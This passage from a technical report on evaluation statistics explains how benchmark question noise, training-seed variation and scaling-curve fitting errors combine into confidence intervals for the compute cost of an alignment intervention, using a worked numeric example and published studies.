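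An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few questions. For example, a model that gets 20 out of 20 right has an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%.

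Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. This shortfall was small, but it grew with fewer questions, and in paired comparisons on small samples, every standard method they tried fell well short of its nominal coverage. They recommend Bayesian intervals for paired comparisons and either Wilson or Bayesian intervals for single scores. Bayesian intervals start from a broad assumption about the possible scores and update it with the results.

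For a paired comparison, the number of disagreements matters more than the number of questions. The worked example has 100 disagreements, which is enough for the normal approximation. A 100-question benchmark with the same disagreement rate would have only about ten. The exact one-sided test would then detect a loss only if the baseline model won at least nine of the ten, a gap of at least eight percentage points.

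### When question noise should count

This report has so far counted question noise as error, which assumes that the 1,000 questions are a sample from a larger population of possible questions. Kotawala notes that without this assumption, the gap on these questions is a fixed quantity and there is nothing to test. If each model in the worked example always gave the same answer to a given question, the treated model would be exactly ten questions worse, with no error from the benchmark.

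Some claims are about a fixed list of questions. Sida Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public, where the goal is to know those answers. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) gives as examples reports of performance on a published benchmark and comparisons of two models on the same problems. Anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same questions, so differences in their difficulty would not make the result vary. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, also treat the benchmark as a finite population. They ask a model only some of the questions and estimate its score on the full list, so the error comes from the questions they skip.

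Another argument for the fixed-list view is that nobody draws benchmark questions at random. Miller describes the larger population of questions as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. A standard error based on that population covers other questions the same process might have produced, but it is little guide to whether the result would hold on a different kind of task.

An alignment tax is usually a claim that the treated model is worse at a wider ability, such as mathematics or programming. Particular test questions matter only as evidence of that. Sida Wang illustrates the danger of ignoring question noise with an example. Suppose about half of a 100-question benchmark, chosen at random and separately for each of two models, leaks into that model's training data, and each model can answer only the questions it has seen. If one model happens to see five more questions than the other, it will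 score higher every time anyone repeats the test, but neither model would be better on new questions.

The error on a developer's estimate of an alignment tax should therefore include question noise, as the paired error of 1.0 point in the worked example does. For a narrower claim, such as the compute needed to match a score on this particular list of questions, the error should include only answer noise, which enough repeated answers would make negligible.

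### Two trained models

Even with unlimited questions and answers, these methods would only establish which of two particular trained models is better. The developer wants to compare two recipes, and either recipe would have produced a somewhat different model with another random seed. None of the error bars above include this training-run noise.

Singh shows that a random choice made while producing a model can change the outcome of a benchmark comparison. The study compared two methods of compressing models, both of which need a small sample of text to set the compressed model's numbers. Singh tested eight combinations of model and benchmark, repeating each comparison with five random samples and giving both methods the same sample each time. In five of the eight combinations, changing the sample changed which method scored higher.

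## Measuring the variation between training runs

Two runs of one recipe with different random seeds start from different initial weights (parameter values) and usually see the training data in a different order, so each update uses a different mix of documents. Even with the same seed, two runs may produce slightly different models, because chips round the results of arithmetic and don't always add numbers in the same order. The rounding differences are tiny, but each update depends on the one before, so they can grow over thousands of updates. Training again with a new seed captures all three sources of variation.

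A developer that adopts an alignment intervention will use it in future runs, with new seeds, so it needs to know how the two recipes compare on average. With the worked example's standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between one baseline run and one treated run has a

standard error from training runs = √(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.7 × √2 ≈ 1.0 point

The gap is only one point, and two runs would differ by at least that much about 31% of the time even if the intervention had no effect.

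### Benchmark scores after pretraining

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their initial weights and saw the same data in the same order. The table gives the standard deviation of their final scores on seven benchmarks. For comparison, the last column gives the standard error of a single score due to the limited number of questions.

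| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Standard error from questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.4 |
| AGIEval (entrance exams) | 2,546 | 23.4% | 0.93 | 0.84 |
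| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 4.1 |

On ARC Challenge, the difference between two single runs of the same recipe would have a standard error of 1.2 points, or possibly more if the data order had varied too. Madaan and colleagues found that the variation stayed roughly constant as the models improved, and they suggest that their figures may hold for models trained for longer.

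They conclude that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% confidence interval for the same benchmark. But this compares one standard deviation with a margin of 1.96 standard errors. Dividing each margin by 1.96 gives the standard error due to the choice of questions. On five of their 14 tests, the variation between seeds (averaged over the course of training) was larger than this standard error. The five include TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

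### Counting the same noise twice

A standard deviation of scores also includes some noise from the benchmark. Two equally capable models will still get different questions right, and on a short test this alone can make their scores differ. If two runs of one recipe disagree on a share d of N questions, and the disagreements are independent of each other, then

standard deviation from disagreements = √(d / 2N)

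Disagreement on just 8% of COPA's 100 questions would produce a standard deviation of 2.0 points, about what Madaan and colleagues measured, so the ten models may have been almost equally good at this kind of question.

The paired error of 1.0 point in the worked example already covers these disagreements. With 1,000 questions and 10% disagreement, the formula gives 0.7 points per run. If the developer had measured its 0.7-point variation between runs on the same 1,000 questions, the disagreements would account for all of it, and adding it to the paired error would count the same noise twice. The worked example therefore assumes that the earlier work used many more questions, so that the 0.7 points reflects real differences in ability between runs.

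A developer without such a large test can subtract the benchmark's share of the variance. Suppose the scores of several runs on the 1,000 questions had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Their variance would be 1.0, and the disagreements would account for 0.5 of it. The remaining 0.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

### Checkpoints as a substitute for seeds

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and the model's score moves up and down from one checkpoint to the next. Measuring this variation requires no extra training, so it would be convenient if it could be used to estimate the variation between seeds.

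*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compares the standard deviation across seeds with the standard deviation across the last checkpoints of a single run, for each benchmark. The comparison used 20 models with a billion parameters, ten differing in their initial weights and ten in their data order. The two standard deviations were closely related, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other explains.) The paper therefore uses the last checkpoints to measure noise.

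Variation between checkpoints shows which benchmarks are noisy, but not necessarily how noisy they are. If the standard deviation between seeds were exactly twice that between checkpoints on every benchmark, R² would be 1, but a developer using checkpoints would underestimate the noise by half. Heineman and colleagues also divide both standard deviations by the average score, which probably raises R² somewhat, because a benchmark with low scores then looks noisy on both measures.

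Checkpoints from one run probably understate the variation between runs, because they share their initial weights and nearly all of their training data, while runs with different seeds are separate from the start. Many training recipes also shrink the updates almost to zero at the end of training, so the last checkpoints are nearly the same model. A developer could correct for this by training a small model with several seeds and measuring the ratio of the standard deviation between seeds to the standard deviation between checkpoints, but it would have to assume that the ratio holds for larger models.

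Even the variation within a run can be large enough to matter. Heineman and colleagues found that ARC Challenge scores spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model. For 30 independent values from a normal distribution, this range would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. A developer that picked the best of those checkpoints for one recipe and the last for the other could easily create a one-point gap. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints reduces the variation within a run but not the differences between seeds.

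### Validation loss

Loss varies little between runs, at least in small models. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five design changes in language models with about 51 million active parameters, each trained on 300 million tokens. Sengupta trained 16 combinations of the changes with two seeds each. The seed set both the initial weights and the part of the dataset the model saw.

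Half the squared difference between two runs of one combination is an estimate of the variance between runs. A single pair gives a very poor estimate, but Sengupta pooled 15 pairs with five runs of the remaining combination and got a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats. This estimate is about as reliable as one from 20 runs of a single recipe, if all the combinations are equally noisy.

The difference between two single runs would then have a standard error of 0.0051 nats. On the curve that Karypis and colleagues fitted, near the loss of their largest baseline, this corresponds to a compute multiple of about 1.05. The 1.0-point standard error in the worked example corresponds to a multiple of 1.58. The comparison is rough because Karypis and colleagues' largest model was about 50 times bigger than Sengupta's, and its variation between runs could be different.

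Sengupta first tried to estimate the noise without repeating any runs, using a standard method that assumes most of the effects under test are close to zero. Many weren't, so the method counted them as noise. The resulting standard deviation was about 0.020 nats, almost six times too high, which hid a real benefit from one of the five changes. In a test of an alignment intervention, the same error could hide a real drop in performance.

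### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Many alignment interventions change what happens after pretraining, so both recipes can start from the same pretrained model. Differences between pretraining runs then don't affect the comparison, but the later training can still vary a lot from run to run.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to reason in Greek, updating only a small set of added parameters. They repeated one recipe with three seeds, which changed the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the data. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The models always output the most likely next word, so random sampling didn't add to the spread.

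Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the variation between runs as roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of a 1,000-question test. The ±3.4 looks like the margin of a 95% interval, which would make the standard error about 1.7 points. The standard deviation between runs would then be about 2.5 times that standard error, although three runs are too few to estimate the ratio with any precision.

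A standard deviation may also be the wrong way to describe this variation. Two of the runs were almost identical, while the third did badly on logic problems and failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect that the third run was an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter. If one run in three failed this way, a comparison of two single runs would include exactly one failure 44% of the time, and the result would look like a large alignment tax or a large improvement, depending on which recipe's run failed. Before trying other seeds, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks interpreting differences between recipes that were all smaller than the gap between these runs.

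The noise depended heavily on the quantity measured. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words. Someone who checked only whether the training changed the intended behaviour would have concluded that the training was very reproducible.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) puts the standard deviation between runs at about 5 points for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. This figure probably doesn't measure variation from training. Verma reports results over four seeds on 30 competition mathematics problems, and the standard deviation there is 4.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter model before any reinforcement learning, so those four seeds can only be repeated tests of one model. A spread of about 5 points for trained models could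 therefore be mostly answer noise, which repeated answers would reduce with much less compute than repeated training. Verma warns against confusing answer noise with variation between training runs, and stresses that only the spread between independent training runs can show how many runs a claim needs.

### What three runs can show

With three runs, the estimate of the standard deviation is very uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate it at 4.4 points and calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The table shows how the uncertainty shrinks with more runs, assuming the results are normally distributed.

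| Runs of one recipe | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, relative to the estimate | 95% multiplier for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 times | 12.7 |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 times | 2.1 |

The multipliers in the last column come from Student's t distribution and replace the usual 1.96, which is correct only when the standard deviation is already known. Three runs sometimes have similar scores by chance, and an interval based on their spread is then much too narrow. The larger multipliers compensate for this.

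For example, suppose three baseline runs scored 69.3%, 70.0% and 70.7%. Their standard deviation is 0.7 points, so the standard error of the average is 0.7 / √3, or 0.40 points. If the 0.7 were known from earlier work, the 95% interval would be 70.0% plus or minus 1.96 × 0.40, or 0.8 points. If these three runs are the only evidence, the margin is 4.3 × 0.40, or 1.7 points. With 1.96 instead of 4.3, the interval would contain the true average only about 81% of the time.

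The multiplier of 4.3 applies to the average of one recipe. When comparing two recipes with three runs each, a developer can pool both sets of runs to estimate the standard deviation, which lowers the multiplier to 2.8 if the two recipes are equally noisy. A developer can also run many different recipes twice each, as Sengupta did. A baseline ladder could supply such pairs if the noise is similar at every size.

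Comparing the noise of two recipes is even harder. Verma concludes that models trained with a 4-bit version of the original weights vary about a third as much as models trained at full precision, based on standard deviations of 2.9 and 8.5 points over four seeds each. The full-precision variance is about nine times the 4-bit variance, but with only four seeds each, the ratio would have to exceed 15 to be significant at the 5% level.

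### Sharing seeds between the two recipes

Developers often give the baseline and treated runs the same seed, so that they start from the same weights and see the same data in the same order. This helps if a seed that is lucky for one recipe tends to be lucky for the other. With r for the correlation between the two recipes' results across seeds,

standard error of the difference = 0.7 × √(2(1 − r))

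A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the error in the worked example from 1.0 to 0.7 points. With no correlation, sharing seeds would not change the error.

The correlation is probably highest when the intervention makes a small change late in training, such as adding a short final stage. An intervention that changes the network's structure may prevent the two runs from starting with the same weights, and one that adds documents changes which texts appear together. Even a small early change can make two runs diverge. In Singh's comparisons, which compression method did better often changed from one text sample to another, even though both methods were given the same sample each time.

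Sengupta's results allow a rough check of whether sharing seeds reduces noise. All 16 combinations with the same seed saw identical batches of data, so a lucky seed could have lowered all 16 losses together. Such a shift would cancel out of the estimated effect of each change. But the differences between the effects estimated from the first seed and those from the second imply a run standard deviation of about 0.0038 nats, no smaller than the 0.0036 estimated from the losses themselves. Sharing seeds therefore seems to have reduced the noise very little here, although two seeds provide only one comparison that could reveal a common shift.

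Sharing seeds takes no extra compute, so it is usually worth doing, but developers should assume it helps only if the data show a benefit. With three shared seeds, a developer can calculate the difference for each seed and use the spread of those differences. The multiplier is then 4.3, compared with 2.8 when the six runs are treated as independent. The paired analysis would typically give a narrower interval only if the correlation between runs sharing a seed were above roughly 0.6.

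### The argument for single runs

Most comparisons of pretraining recipes still use one run per recipe, mainly because of cost. A developer with a fixed budget can repeat a comparison at one model size or run it at several sizes, and the second option also shows whether the effect changes with scale.

In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) make a reasonable case for this approach. They trained hundreds of models with the same seed to compare ways of lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) during training. Lowering it to zero, instead of to a tenth of its peak, reduced the loss by 0.7% to 1.6% at three model sizes. Larger datasets and smaller batches increased the advantage, as their theory predicted. A pattern like this across many single runs is unlikely to be due to chance. They also repeated their 111-million-parameter runs with five seeds and found very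 little variation in loss.

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey et al., 2026) compares a new network design with the standard one at five sizes up to 1.7 billion parameters, using one run of each design per size and matching the seed and data order. The new design had a lower loss at every size, by 0.042 to 0.068 nats. The paper then repeats the comparison with three seeds at the second-smallest size, using half the usual data, and finds the advantage significant (p < 0.005).

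Both groups were looking for effects much larger than the noise. The smallest of Monea and colleagues' gaps is about eight times the standard error that Sengupta's figure implies for a pair of runs. A developer testing an alignment intervention usually hopes that it raises the loss only slightly, and an increase of 0.005 nats would be no larger than that standard error. Low variation in loss also doesn't show that benchmark scores are stable. Monea and colleagues report gains of 2.3 to 3.1 points in the average score on five benchmarks, also from single runs, and judging those gains requires a separate estimate of the noise in benchmark scores.

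Verma would accept a single seed for some measurements, such as a system's speed over many prompts, where the variation within one run limits the error. But Verma rejects a single seed for a two-point accuracy gain, and for any claim that a method is stable from run to run.

An intervention can also make training less stable, and repeating only the baseline would miss this. Bergsma and colleagues found low variation between runs except with a constant learning rate at the highest setting, where the training loss sometimes jumped suddenly and some runs never fully recovered. If an alignment intervention had this effect, the treated recipe would have a larger standard deviation than the baseline, and a single good run would not reveal the problem. A developer that can run only a few repeats, at a small scale, should therefore use some of them on the treated recipe.

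## Estimating the error in the baseline scaling curve

The worked example treats the baseline's local slope, 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, as known, but a developer has to estimate it from a ladder of often only four to six models. Each model's score contains training-run noise and benchmark noise, so a second ladder trained with the same recipe would give a different slope, and the same one-point gap would convert to a different compute multiple.

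### The standard error of the slope

Suppose the developer's ladder has five models, the largest of which is the baseline model. The table shows their scores and the best-fitting straight line.

| Compute relative to the baseline | Score | Fitted line | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 60.9% | 60.0% | 0.9 |
| 1/32 | 61.1% | 62.5% | −1.4 |
| 1/10 | 65.1% | 65.0% | 0.1 |
| 1/3.2 | 67.9% | 67.5% | 0.4 |
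| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.0 |

The line rises by 5.0 points per tenfold increase. The residuals, which are the differences between the scores and the line, show how noisy the scores are. With n for the number of models,

residual standard deviation = √(sum of squared residuals / (n − 2)) = √(2.94 / 3) ≈ 0.99 points

The formula divides by n − 2 because a line has two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope, and would pass exactly through any two points. With xᵢ for the base-10 logarithm of each model's compute and x̄ for the average of these,

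standard error of the slope = residual standard deviation / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²) = 0.99 / √2.5 ≈ 0.63

With three residual degrees of freedom, Student's t multiplier is 3.18, so the 95% interval for the slope runs from 3.0 to 7.0. Even if the benchmark gap were known to be exactly one point, the compute multiple could be between 1.39 and 2.15.

The residuals are about as large as expected, since training-run noise of 0.7 points and each model's 0.7-point share of the paired benchmark error combine to 0.99 points. Much larger residuals would suggest that the scores don't lie on a straight line. A developer who trusted the noise estimates from other experiments could use the multiplier of 1.96, which would narrow the interval to between 3.8 and 6.2.

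The range of the ladder matters more than the number of models. Five models spanning only a factor of ten would give a standard error of 1.25, twice that of the five in the table. Four models, two at each end of the hundredfold range, would give a smaller error than the table's five, 0.5, but would not reveal whether the curve bends in between. A ladder can also be too wide, because the average slope over the whole range may differ from the slope near the baseline.

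Residuals can't reveal every error in the slope. If the 1,000 questions happened to include too many that only larger models can answer, the line would be too steep, but the scores could still lie close to it. To include this error in the estimate, the developer can resample the questions, recalculate all five scores and fit the line again.

### The delta method

When the fitted curve is a power law with a floor, the local slope depends on several parameters at once, and their errors are related. The delta method starts from the derivatives of the result with respect to each parameter, which make up the Jacobian J. It combines them with the parameters' covariance matrix, which contains the size of each parameter's error and how the errors vary together:

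variance of the result = Jᵀ × covariance matrix × J

Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, used this method with Student's t multipliers. They compared CLIP and MaMMUT, two ways of training models on images and captions. For a CLIP model trained with more compute than any in their fit, they predicted 79.6% accuracy on ImageNet, an image classification test, with an interval from 78.8% to 80.4%. An earlier project had measured 79.2% for such a model.

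In the worked example, the logarithm of the multiple is the gap divided by the slope, so its derivative with respect to the slope is −gap / slope², or −0.04. By the delta method, a standard error of 0.63 in the slope gives the logarithm a standard error of 0.025, and the interval for the multiple runs from 1.32 to 1.90. Converting the ends of the slope's interval directly gave 1.39 to 2.15. The intervals differ because the delta method treats the relation between the slope and the logarithm as a straight line, which is a poor approximation when the slope is this uncertain.

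### Resampling whole training runs

The bootstrap avoids that approximation. The developer draws training runs at random from the ladder, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. The developer then refits the curve, recalculates the result, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) used 1,500 such samples to put error bars on a scaling law.

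Resampling the runs works well with dozens of them but badly with five. In a five-model ladder, 58% of resamples contain at most three different models, so a curve with three parameters can usually pass exactly through them. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses the wild bootstrap, which keeps every compute level. It multiplies each residual by a random factor, adds the result back to the fitted curve, and refits. But with few models, the residuals are smaller than the true errors because the curve bends towards the points. In the worked example, randomly flipping the signs of the residuals would give the slope a standard error of 0.46 instead of 0.63.

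A refit also has to start from scratch. The best-known failure is in the 2022 paper that introduced the Chinchilla model. The paper fitted a scaling law to more than 400 training runs and gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that describes how the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published figure, resampled them 4,000 times and found an interval about 50 times wider. The original interval would have required about 600,000 runs.

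One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later attributed the narrow interval to the fitting program, which had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The smaller numbers made the program stop too early, so the parameters in each resample hardly moved from their starting values. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reproduced the narrow interval by starting every refit from the original solution, a common shortcut. A developer can check for this problem by refitting some resamples from several starting points.

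Runs that share a source of error should be resampled as a group, just as questions about the same passage should be. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), for instance, resamples groups of runs with the same compute budget and architecture.

Checkpoints need the same treatment, because scoring more of them doesn't make up for having too few runs. Suppose the developer scores ten late checkpoints from each of the five models and fits a line through all 50 scores. A run with a lucky seed will probably score high at all ten checkpoints. If the ten scores from each run were identical, the line would not change, but the usual formula would give the slope a standard error of 0.16 instead of 0.63. The interval would shrink from 3.0–7.0 to 4.7–5.3, even though the extra scores added no information. Resampling the 50 scores individually has the same flaw, since almost every resample would include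 checkpoints from all five runs.

### The wrong formula

All these intervals assume that the formula is right. To see how much a wrong formula can matter, suppose the baseline's true loss curve has a floor of 1.8 nats, and the distance above the floor shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in compute. Both numbers are close to what Besiroglu and colleagues' fit implies for models with a good balance of size and data. Without noise, four ladder models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, would have losses of 3.15, 2.70, 2.40 and 2.20.

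A power law without a floor is a straight line when loss and compute are both on logarithmic axes. The best line through these four points has an exponent of −0.052. At the largest model, the fitted curve falls by 0.26 nats per tenfold increase in compute, while the true curve falls by 0.16, so the fit is about 1.6 times as steep as it should be.

Now suppose a treated model with the same compute as the largest baseline has a loss of 2.25. The true compute multiple is

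((2.25 − 1.8) / (2.20 − 1.8))^(1/0.176) ≈ 1.95

and the fit without a floor gives

(2.25 / 2.20)^(1/0.052) ≈ 1.54

So the floorless fit makes the alignment tax look much smaller than it is. At the low-compute end, the fitted curve is too flat and makes the tax look too large. Both calculations compare the treated model with the baseline's position on the curve. Without that step, the floorless fit would give the baseline itself a multiple of 1.37, because the baseline's loss lies above the fitted curve.

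The table shows the same calculation for other assumed floors. Each exponent comes from a regression on the logarithm of the distance above the assumed floor.

| Assumed floor (nats) | Largest residual on the ladder (nats) | Multiple for a loss of 2.25 | Compute needed for a loss of 2.00, relative to the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.053 | 1.54 | 5 |
| 1.7 | 0.012 | 1.86 | 26 |
| 1.8 (true value) | 0 | 1.95 | 51 |
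| 1.9 | 0.019 | 2.11 | 223 |

A developer should notice that the floorless fit is wrong, because its residuals are more than ten times the 0.0036 nats that Sengupta measured between small runs, and they follow a pattern, with the two end points above the curve and the middle points below it. A floor that is wrong by 0.1 would be harder to spot. It changes the compute multiple only modestly, because the matching baseline lies inside the ladder, but it changes the extrapolation in the last column by a factor of two to four.

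In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found much larger disagreements on four real ladders. The usual procedure starts from a grid of initial guesses and keeps the best solution. Other curves that fitted the data at least as well differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. These differences arose far beyond the data, at up to 300 times the largest training run. They are a good reason to distrust a long extrapolation, but weak evidence about the error in a multiple read from inside the ladder. Mlodozeniec and Frei also note that each point is a single run, and that their method doesn't account for chance differences between runs.

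In Nezhurina and colleagues' results, fits without a floor gave narrower intervals than fits with one, and those intervals missed the measured score in all ten predictions, which covered six models. The intervals from fits with a floor missed five times, perhaps partly because they include uncertainty about the curve but not the noise in the new model's own score. For their largest MaMMUT model, which scored 79.4%, the fit without a floor predicted 82.5% accuracy (interval 82.2% to 82.8%), while the fit with a floor predicted 79.7% (interval 78.7% to 80.7%).

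A developer can fit two or three plausible formulas, leaving the largest ladder model out of the fit to test which formula predicts it best. The developer can then report how much the compute multiple changes from one formula to another.

### Coverage of the ladder

Compute depends on both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and many ladders keep the ratio of the two fixed. The Chinchilla formula gives each its own term:

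L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the floor. If the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, the terms in N and D shrink at nearly the same rate. With the Chinchilla exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, a 15-fold increase in model size changes the ratio between the two terms by only 18%. The results of such runs therefore can't show how much of the improvement comes from more parameters and how much from more tokens.

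Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that the separate coefficients are nearly impossible to determine from a single ratio of tokens to parameters. They also trained models with 5 million to 77 million parameters to compare two designs. One used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other was a grid that combined 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes. The grid predicted the losses of held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons, although the fixed ratios fitted their own training data more closely.

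That percentage covers variation in the fitting procedure but not variation between training runs, because the comparisons use the same single run for each combination of model size and data. Other experiments give weaker evidence for the grid. It won only 19 of 30 comparisons in a preliminary test with 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, and grid-like subsets won about half the time on ten public collections of training results.

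For a new ladder, Kricheli and colleagues recommend splitting the runs equally between two widely separated ratios of tokens to parameters, such as 20 and 400, and using a wide spread of model sizes. Of the 24 published designs they checked, 13 failed their test for sufficient coverage.

Estimating a compute multiple often doesn't require this much coverage. Kricheli and colleagues show that models trained at one fixed ratio are enough to determine the combined curve of loss against compute at that ratio. If the treated model has the same ratio as the ladder, the developer can read the multiple from that curve. The ladder is inadequate if the treated model has a very different ratio, for example because the intervention adds a lot of training data without making the model bigger.

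### Benchmarks without a stable curve

There may be no reliable formula to fit to benchmark accuracy. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

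The curve's shape also changed between experiments. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean curve in one study but not in another, which used fewer answer options and differed in other details. A developer therefore can't safely use a slope from someone else's ladder, even for the same benchmark.

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), whose tasks Lourie and colleagues re-examined, predicted accuracy averaged over many tasks well but found individual tasks much noisier. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks, and the errors tended to be larger on noisier benchmarks. On four of the tasks, including MMLU, the prediction was off by about 2% to 3% of the score. At a score of 70%, that would be 1.4 to 2.1 points, which is more than the gap in the worked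 example.

### Curves traced within one run

A developer can save compute by tracing the baseline curve from checkpoints of a single run, as Roland and colleagues did. But an early checkpoint usually has a higher loss than the model the recipe would have produced with that much compute. Most recipes lower the learning rate during training. This reduces the loss beyond what the extra data achieves, but much of the reduction happens after the early checkpoints.

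In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) model the two effects separately. In their formula, a power law in the sum of the learning rates so far gives the loss at a constant rate, and a second term subtracts the benefit of lowering the rate. That benefit is roughly proportional to how far the rate has fallen. They warn that a law for final losses is biased when applied to intermediate steps.

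On the loss curve from the floor example, a fully trained model with half the compute of the largest one would have a loss of 2.25. Suppose the largest model's halfway checkpoint has a loss of 2.28 because its learning rate is still high. Loss then falls faster with compute within the run than between completed runs. If a treated model has a loss of 2.25, interpolating between the halfway checkpoint and the final model would give it a compute multiple of 1.54 instead of 1.95.

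The last few checkpoints can produce the opposite error. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) points out that the loss stops changing as the learning rate approaches zero, which makes a model look as if it has finished learning. A slope estimated from these checkpoints would be too flat and would exaggerate the multiple.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for fitting scaling laws. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that fits using whole training curves predicted losses well. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found that using intermediate checkpoints only sometimes made fits more stable. An error small enough to ignore when predicting a loss can still be too large when estimating a compute multiple. In the floor example, an error of 0.02 nats is less than 1% of the largest model's loss, but it corresponds to a compute multiple of 1.32.

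Nezhurina and colleagues repeated their comparison with a constant learning rate, which lets one run supply many points on the curve. MaMMUT still overtook CLIP at about the same compute, but the fitted coefficients changed a lot. MaMMUT's exponent for ImageNet error rose from 0.23 to 0.38, and its error floor from 8% to 20%. Both fits give a local slope of roughly 11 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁰ operations, but at 10²¹ the slope is roughly 7 in the original fit and 5 in the constant-rate fit. The constant-rate method takes less compute and was good enough to rank the two designs, but it could give a noticeably different compute multiple near the top of the compute range.

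A better way to get several points from one run is to finish the learning-rate schedule at each point. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training at a constant learning rate and, whenever the developers wanted a finished model, starting a branch in which the rate fell to zero. The main run could continue unchanged. Each branch produces a finished model at its own compute level, which removes most of the bias from an unfinished schedule. The branches still share their initial weights and most of their training data, so they count as one run in a bootstrap.

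## Combining the errors into one interval

The one-point gap in the worked example has two errors of about the same size, 1.0 point from the benchmark and 0.99 points from training runs. The two are independent, so their variances add:

standard error of the gap = √(1.0² + 0.99²) ≈ 1.41 points

The 95% interval for the gap is 1 ± 2.76 points, or −1.76 to 3.76. Dividing both ends by the slope of 5 and raising 10 to each result gives a compute multiple between 0.45 and 5.6, around the estimate of 1.58. The treated model might need less than a fifth of the baseline's compute to match its score, or more than twice as much.

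Because the errors add as squares, removing one of them reduces the total error by less than that error's own size. With unlimited questions and answers, the interval would still run from about 0.65 to 3.9.

Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it uses the normal multiplier of 1.96 and treats the standard deviation between runs as known. If the developer had estimated the 0.7 points from three earlier runs, a standard approximation for combining a well-measured variance with a poorly measured one would raise the multiplier to about 2.3. The interval would then be 0.36 to 7.0.

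### Working in log compute

The calculation above built the interval on the logarithm of the multiple, which is just the gap divided by the slope:

log₁₀(compute multiple) = gap / slope = 0.20, with a standard error of 1.41 / 5 = 0.28

On this scale the interval is symmetric, from −0.35 to 0.75. After conversion it runs from 0.45 to 5.6, which is not symmetric around 1.58 because the upper end is much further away. An accurate short form is "1.58, multiplied or divided by 3.6".

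If the multiple is reported with a symmetric error, the usual error-propagation formula gives 1.58 ± 2.0, or −0.4 to 3.6. The lower limit is meaningless because a multiple can't be negative, and the upper limit is far below the log interval's 5.6. Inverting the ends of the log interval also gives the interval for the compute ratio, which is 0.63 with an interval of 0.18 to 2.2.

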